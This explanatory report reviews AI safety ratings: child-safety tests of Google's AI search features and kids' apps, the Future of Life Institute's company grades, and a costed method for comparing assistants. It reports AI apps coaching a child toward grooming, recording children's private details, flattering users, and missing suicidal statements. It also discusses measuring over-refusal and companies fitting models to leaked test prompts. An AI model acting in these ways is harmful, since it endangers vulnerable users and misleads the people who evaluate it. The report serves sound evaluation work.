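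That 95% belongs to what Common Sense Media calls a Red Line, a harm so severe that it sets a separate standard for it. There are five, including help with disordered eating and with access to dangerous substances, and both features failed all of them. A separate pass mark has an advantage over a weighted mean, because good homework help can't make up for a missed emergency. (AI Mode did complete every homework assignment the researchers gave it, which they counted against it.)

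However, the standard counts missed emergencies but not false alarms, so a company could pass by adding a crisis hotline number everywhere, and users might stop noticing it. Common Sense Media argues that offering crisis resources to someone who doesn't need them does no harm. But the two reviews it cites examined whether asking people about suicide causes harm, not whether showing a hotline number under every gloomy search does. The number also has to work. Axios reported in *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* that both features recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023.

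Google told Axios that the report tested "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" unlike real searches, and that it couldn't recreate or verify the findings. It also said it shows crisis hotlines when they are relevant, and that parents can turn off search entirely. The objection about ambiguity has some force for indirect remarks, on which AI Overview responded properly about half the time, but less for explicit statements of suicidal intent, 29% of which it missed. Google had seen a draft and told Common Sense Media that it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but the researchers hadn't verified those changes when they published.

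Common Sense Media receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, but currently none from Google for this work. It says funders have no role in testing or scoring, and it has also criticised ChatGPT and Claude. Readers who worry about the funding can check the prompts and pass marks, which would be the same regardless of who funded the work.

KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* reports a similar, largely automated test of 11 apps. An AI model played a child of 10 to 12 or a teenager of 13 to 17, and another AI model graded the conversations for 26 risks. KORA's staff also ran 22 checks on features that parents and children can see, such as sign-up, settings and privacy policies. They combined the results into a score out of 100 and a grade from A to E for each app. No app got an A, one got a B, and 47% of the 1,144 conversations failed.

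The apps usually handled explicit subjects such as sexual abuse and hate speech well, but they did worse on grooming, emotional dependence and privacy. Seven of the 11 coached a child on how to get closer to a man in his twenties, and ten recorded a child's full name, address and school routine without cautioning the child. The apps' settings also looked safer than their conversations, so a parent who checked only the controls would have overestimated how safe the apps were.

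KORA found that whether an app flatters the child predicted its safety better than anything else did. If that holds up, it is a good reason for other safety scores to include sycophancy soon. But 11 apps is a small sample, and part of the correlation may be automatic if the judge lowered safety scores for flattery in the same conversations. Each app also had only 104 conversations covering 26 risks, or about four per risk, which is enough to find a bad exchange but not to estimate how often one happens.

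KORA acknowledges that an AI may not talk the way children do, and that short conversations miss attachment that builds over weeks. It publishes the conversations, so critics can check how the judge scored them. Its article includes no replies from the companies.

### Grading the company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how they manage risk. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it says it wants the grades to put pressure on companies' reputations. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from published documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies.

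The institute's grades can be set beside those that Emmerson and colleagues gave the same companies' models.

| Company | Institute's overall grade | Institute's grade for current harms | Emmerson and colleagues' grade for its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | B |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | C+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | C |
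| xAI | F | F | C+ |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F+ |

The two projects agree about the top and bottom of the list but not about xAI, whose models came third in the tests by Emmerson and colleagues, well ahead of Google's. The institute's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Both findings can be right, since a model can refuse well in a test even if its maker has no plan for what to do if it stops refusing. The projects also used different evidence, and with 18 models across nine companies, there were only about two models per company.

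The overall grade can mislead someone choosing an assistant. Meta came fourth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba, but did worse than both on current harms, the area closest to what users experience. Much of the grade depends on governance, published safety plans and "existential safety", which covers preparations against losing control of very powerful AI. No company got more than a D+ on existential safety. These three areas matter more to someone who wants their subscription to support a careful company than to someone who wants sound medical advice.

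Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can recompute the grades, because the institute let each expert decide how much each indicator should count and keeps the individual grades confidential. Averaging seven people's judgements is a reasonable way to assess something as hard to measure as governance, but it makes small gaps meaningless, such as the one between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87 on the institute's four-point scale. The reviewers also didn't consider anything after 3 June 2026, six days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard that it soon had to make visible.

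OpenAI and Google replied to the previous edition, published in December 2025, in The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*. OpenAI said it worked with independent experts to build strong safeguards and tested its models rigorously. Google pointed to its Frontier Safety Framework, a document on spotting severe risks before they appear. In the replies as printed, neither company disputed a particular grade. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in that edition to C in the July one, while Google's stayed at C.

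### Whether people act on safety information

A score can change a company's sales only if people see it, understand it and choose differently because of it. Emmerson and colleagues partly tested whether people understand it by having 21 people explore their dashboard and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it didn't represent. Twelve said they could tell when evidence was missing or when a score was not enough to call a company safe.

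Participants reported how well they understood the score, but nobody checked whether they had understood it correctly. They were also a convenience sample, recruited because they were easy to reach. Still, the pattern is a warning for anyone who publishes a safety score, because a person who sees a B+ for weapons and cyberattacks may assume that the assistant also gives safe advice about medicines.

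People may not choose the assistant they say they would choose. Survey respondents give up nothing by preferring the safer assistant, but in an app store it may cost more, refuse more requests or be less agreeable. The experiments on sycophancy suggest that many people would miss the agreeable manner.

Researchers can narrow the gap with a choice experiment, in which people repeatedly pick between two subscriptions that differ in price, quality and safety grade. Suppose that, in the fitted model, each step up in safety grade adds 0.8 points to an assistant's appeal and each extra pound a month subtracts 0.1. People then behave as if one grade were worth 0.8/0.1 = £8 a month. If nobody has to pay, that is still only a stated value. To give participants a reason to answer honestly, researchers can pick one of each participant's answers at random, provide the subscription they chose and deduct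 its price from their fee. Conlon and Schwardmann used a similar method in their study of flattery.

Download and subscription figures after a public dispute show actual choices, but people make those choices for several reasons. News coverage of a company attracts curious people as well as driving away worried ones, and a customer may leave over politics, price or a rival's new model released the same week. Download figures also don't show who kept using the app. The figures are more useful if the dispute reached only some customers, such as those in one country or language, because researchers can then compare them with other customers before and after the dispute.

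A comparison site could measure the effect of a safety grade by showing it to half its visitors, chosen at random. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 visitors who don't see the grade subscribe to the safer assistant, compared with 2,400 of 10,000 who do see it. The grade would then have raised the subscription rate from 20% to 24%, a difference that chance would rarely produce in groups this large. The site could ask both groups two months later which assistant they still use to see whether the effect lasted.

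Some people can't choose their AI assistant. A child with a school laptop gets Google's AI answers because the school bought that laptop, and Common Sense Media found that parents cannot turn off AI Overview without also turning off search. In such cases, the person who can use a safety score is the school's purchasing officer, who can ask Google for a setting that a family can't request.

### A fair comparison, step by step, with its costs

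A publisher who wants to compare assistants fairly can combine the better parts of these methods. The hours below are rough planning estimates for testing five assistants on 100 pairs of requests. Putting each of the 200 requests to each assistant three times produces 3,000 answers.

1. **Write the requests in pairs.** One version should deserve an answer and the other a refusal, and experts should agree beforehand which is which. AIMS Lab's *XSTest* lists 450 prompts of this kind, but marks the set as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates models well, so the publisher will need new ones. Some pairs should test flattery instead, by telling the same quarrel from each side. At an hour per pair, including the experts' check, this takes 100 hours.

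2. **Score liking and accuracy separately.** Experts mark every answer for accuracy and safety without knowing which assistant wrote it, and volunteers say how much they like a sample of 500. The experts need 100 hours at two minutes an answer. Five volunteers per sampled answer, at a minute each, add about 42. AI judges could do some of the marking. Those used by Emmerson and colleagues agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but since some AI judges go easy on refusals, experts should check a good share of their marks.

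3. **Give credit for abstention.** The publisher adds 30 questions that have no available answer, gives "I don't know" more than a wrong answer, and states the penalty for errors. Writing the questions takes about 15 hours and marking the 450 answers another 15. The size of the credit needs thought. In the October version of its capability index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on factual questions 10% of the weight and avoiding made-up answers 5%. A model that improved by 20 points on the second measure alone would gain one point overall. That is as much as separated Claude Opus 5.5 from GPT-6 Astra at the top, but a loss of 10 points in accuracy would cancel it.

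4. **Include long conversations.** Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on teenagers' mental health with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, and found that safeguards which did somewhat better in single exchanges "degraded dramatically" in extended ones. Twenty scripts of about 30 messages take 20 hours to write. Running each once on five assistants yields 100 transcripts, which take some 33 hours to read. A fault that occurs in one long conversation out of 20 would still have only a 64% chance of appearing for a given assistant.

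5. **Hide the prompts and rotate them.** Companies can find test questions in their own logs, so even private prompts wear out. Replacing a third of the pairs before each later round takes about 33 hours. Rewording old prompts is quicker, but when Emmerson and colleagues had a person check a sample of their altered items, only 83% still tested the same harm, so somebody has to read them all. NewsGuard gets fresh material each quarter by using false claims then in the news. The other cost of secrecy is trust, because readers cannot check prompts they can't see. The publisher can let an outside expert inspect the live set and print each prompt once it retires.

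6. **Publish the weights, and choose them before seeing the results.** This takes perhaps a day, plus the time spent answering companies that dislike the choice. Readers should get the separate scores too, so that they can apply their own weights, and a plain line beside the total that names what nobody tested.

7. **Retest after updates.** A full repeat every time a company changes its model would be too expensive for most publishers, but a short check may do. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed how 192 models did on eight safety benchmarks. For several of these, about ten well-chosen questions could stand in for the whole test, which cut the cost by 97 to 99%, and the method could also detect that a company had switched the model behind its programming interface. Ten questions put three times to five assistants give 150 answers,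 or five hours of marking. A surprising result is then the signal for a full retest. The method needs results from many models to identify the best questions, so a brand-new test can't use it at once, and ten questions won't catch a rare failure.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also give a reason not to combine everything into one score. Three separate factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context. An assistant can be strong on one factor and weak on another, and a single score would hide the weakness from the people it matters to.

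The first round takes about 330 hours, or nearly nine weeks of work for one person. A consumer association could manage that, but a journalist with only an afternoon could not. In a week, a reviewer could write 20 pairs, put them once to five assistants and have an expert mark the 200 answers. With only 20 harmful requests, however, the difference between an assistant that refuses 19 and one that refuses 16 could easily be due to chance, so the reviewer would do better to print the worst answers than to announce a winner.
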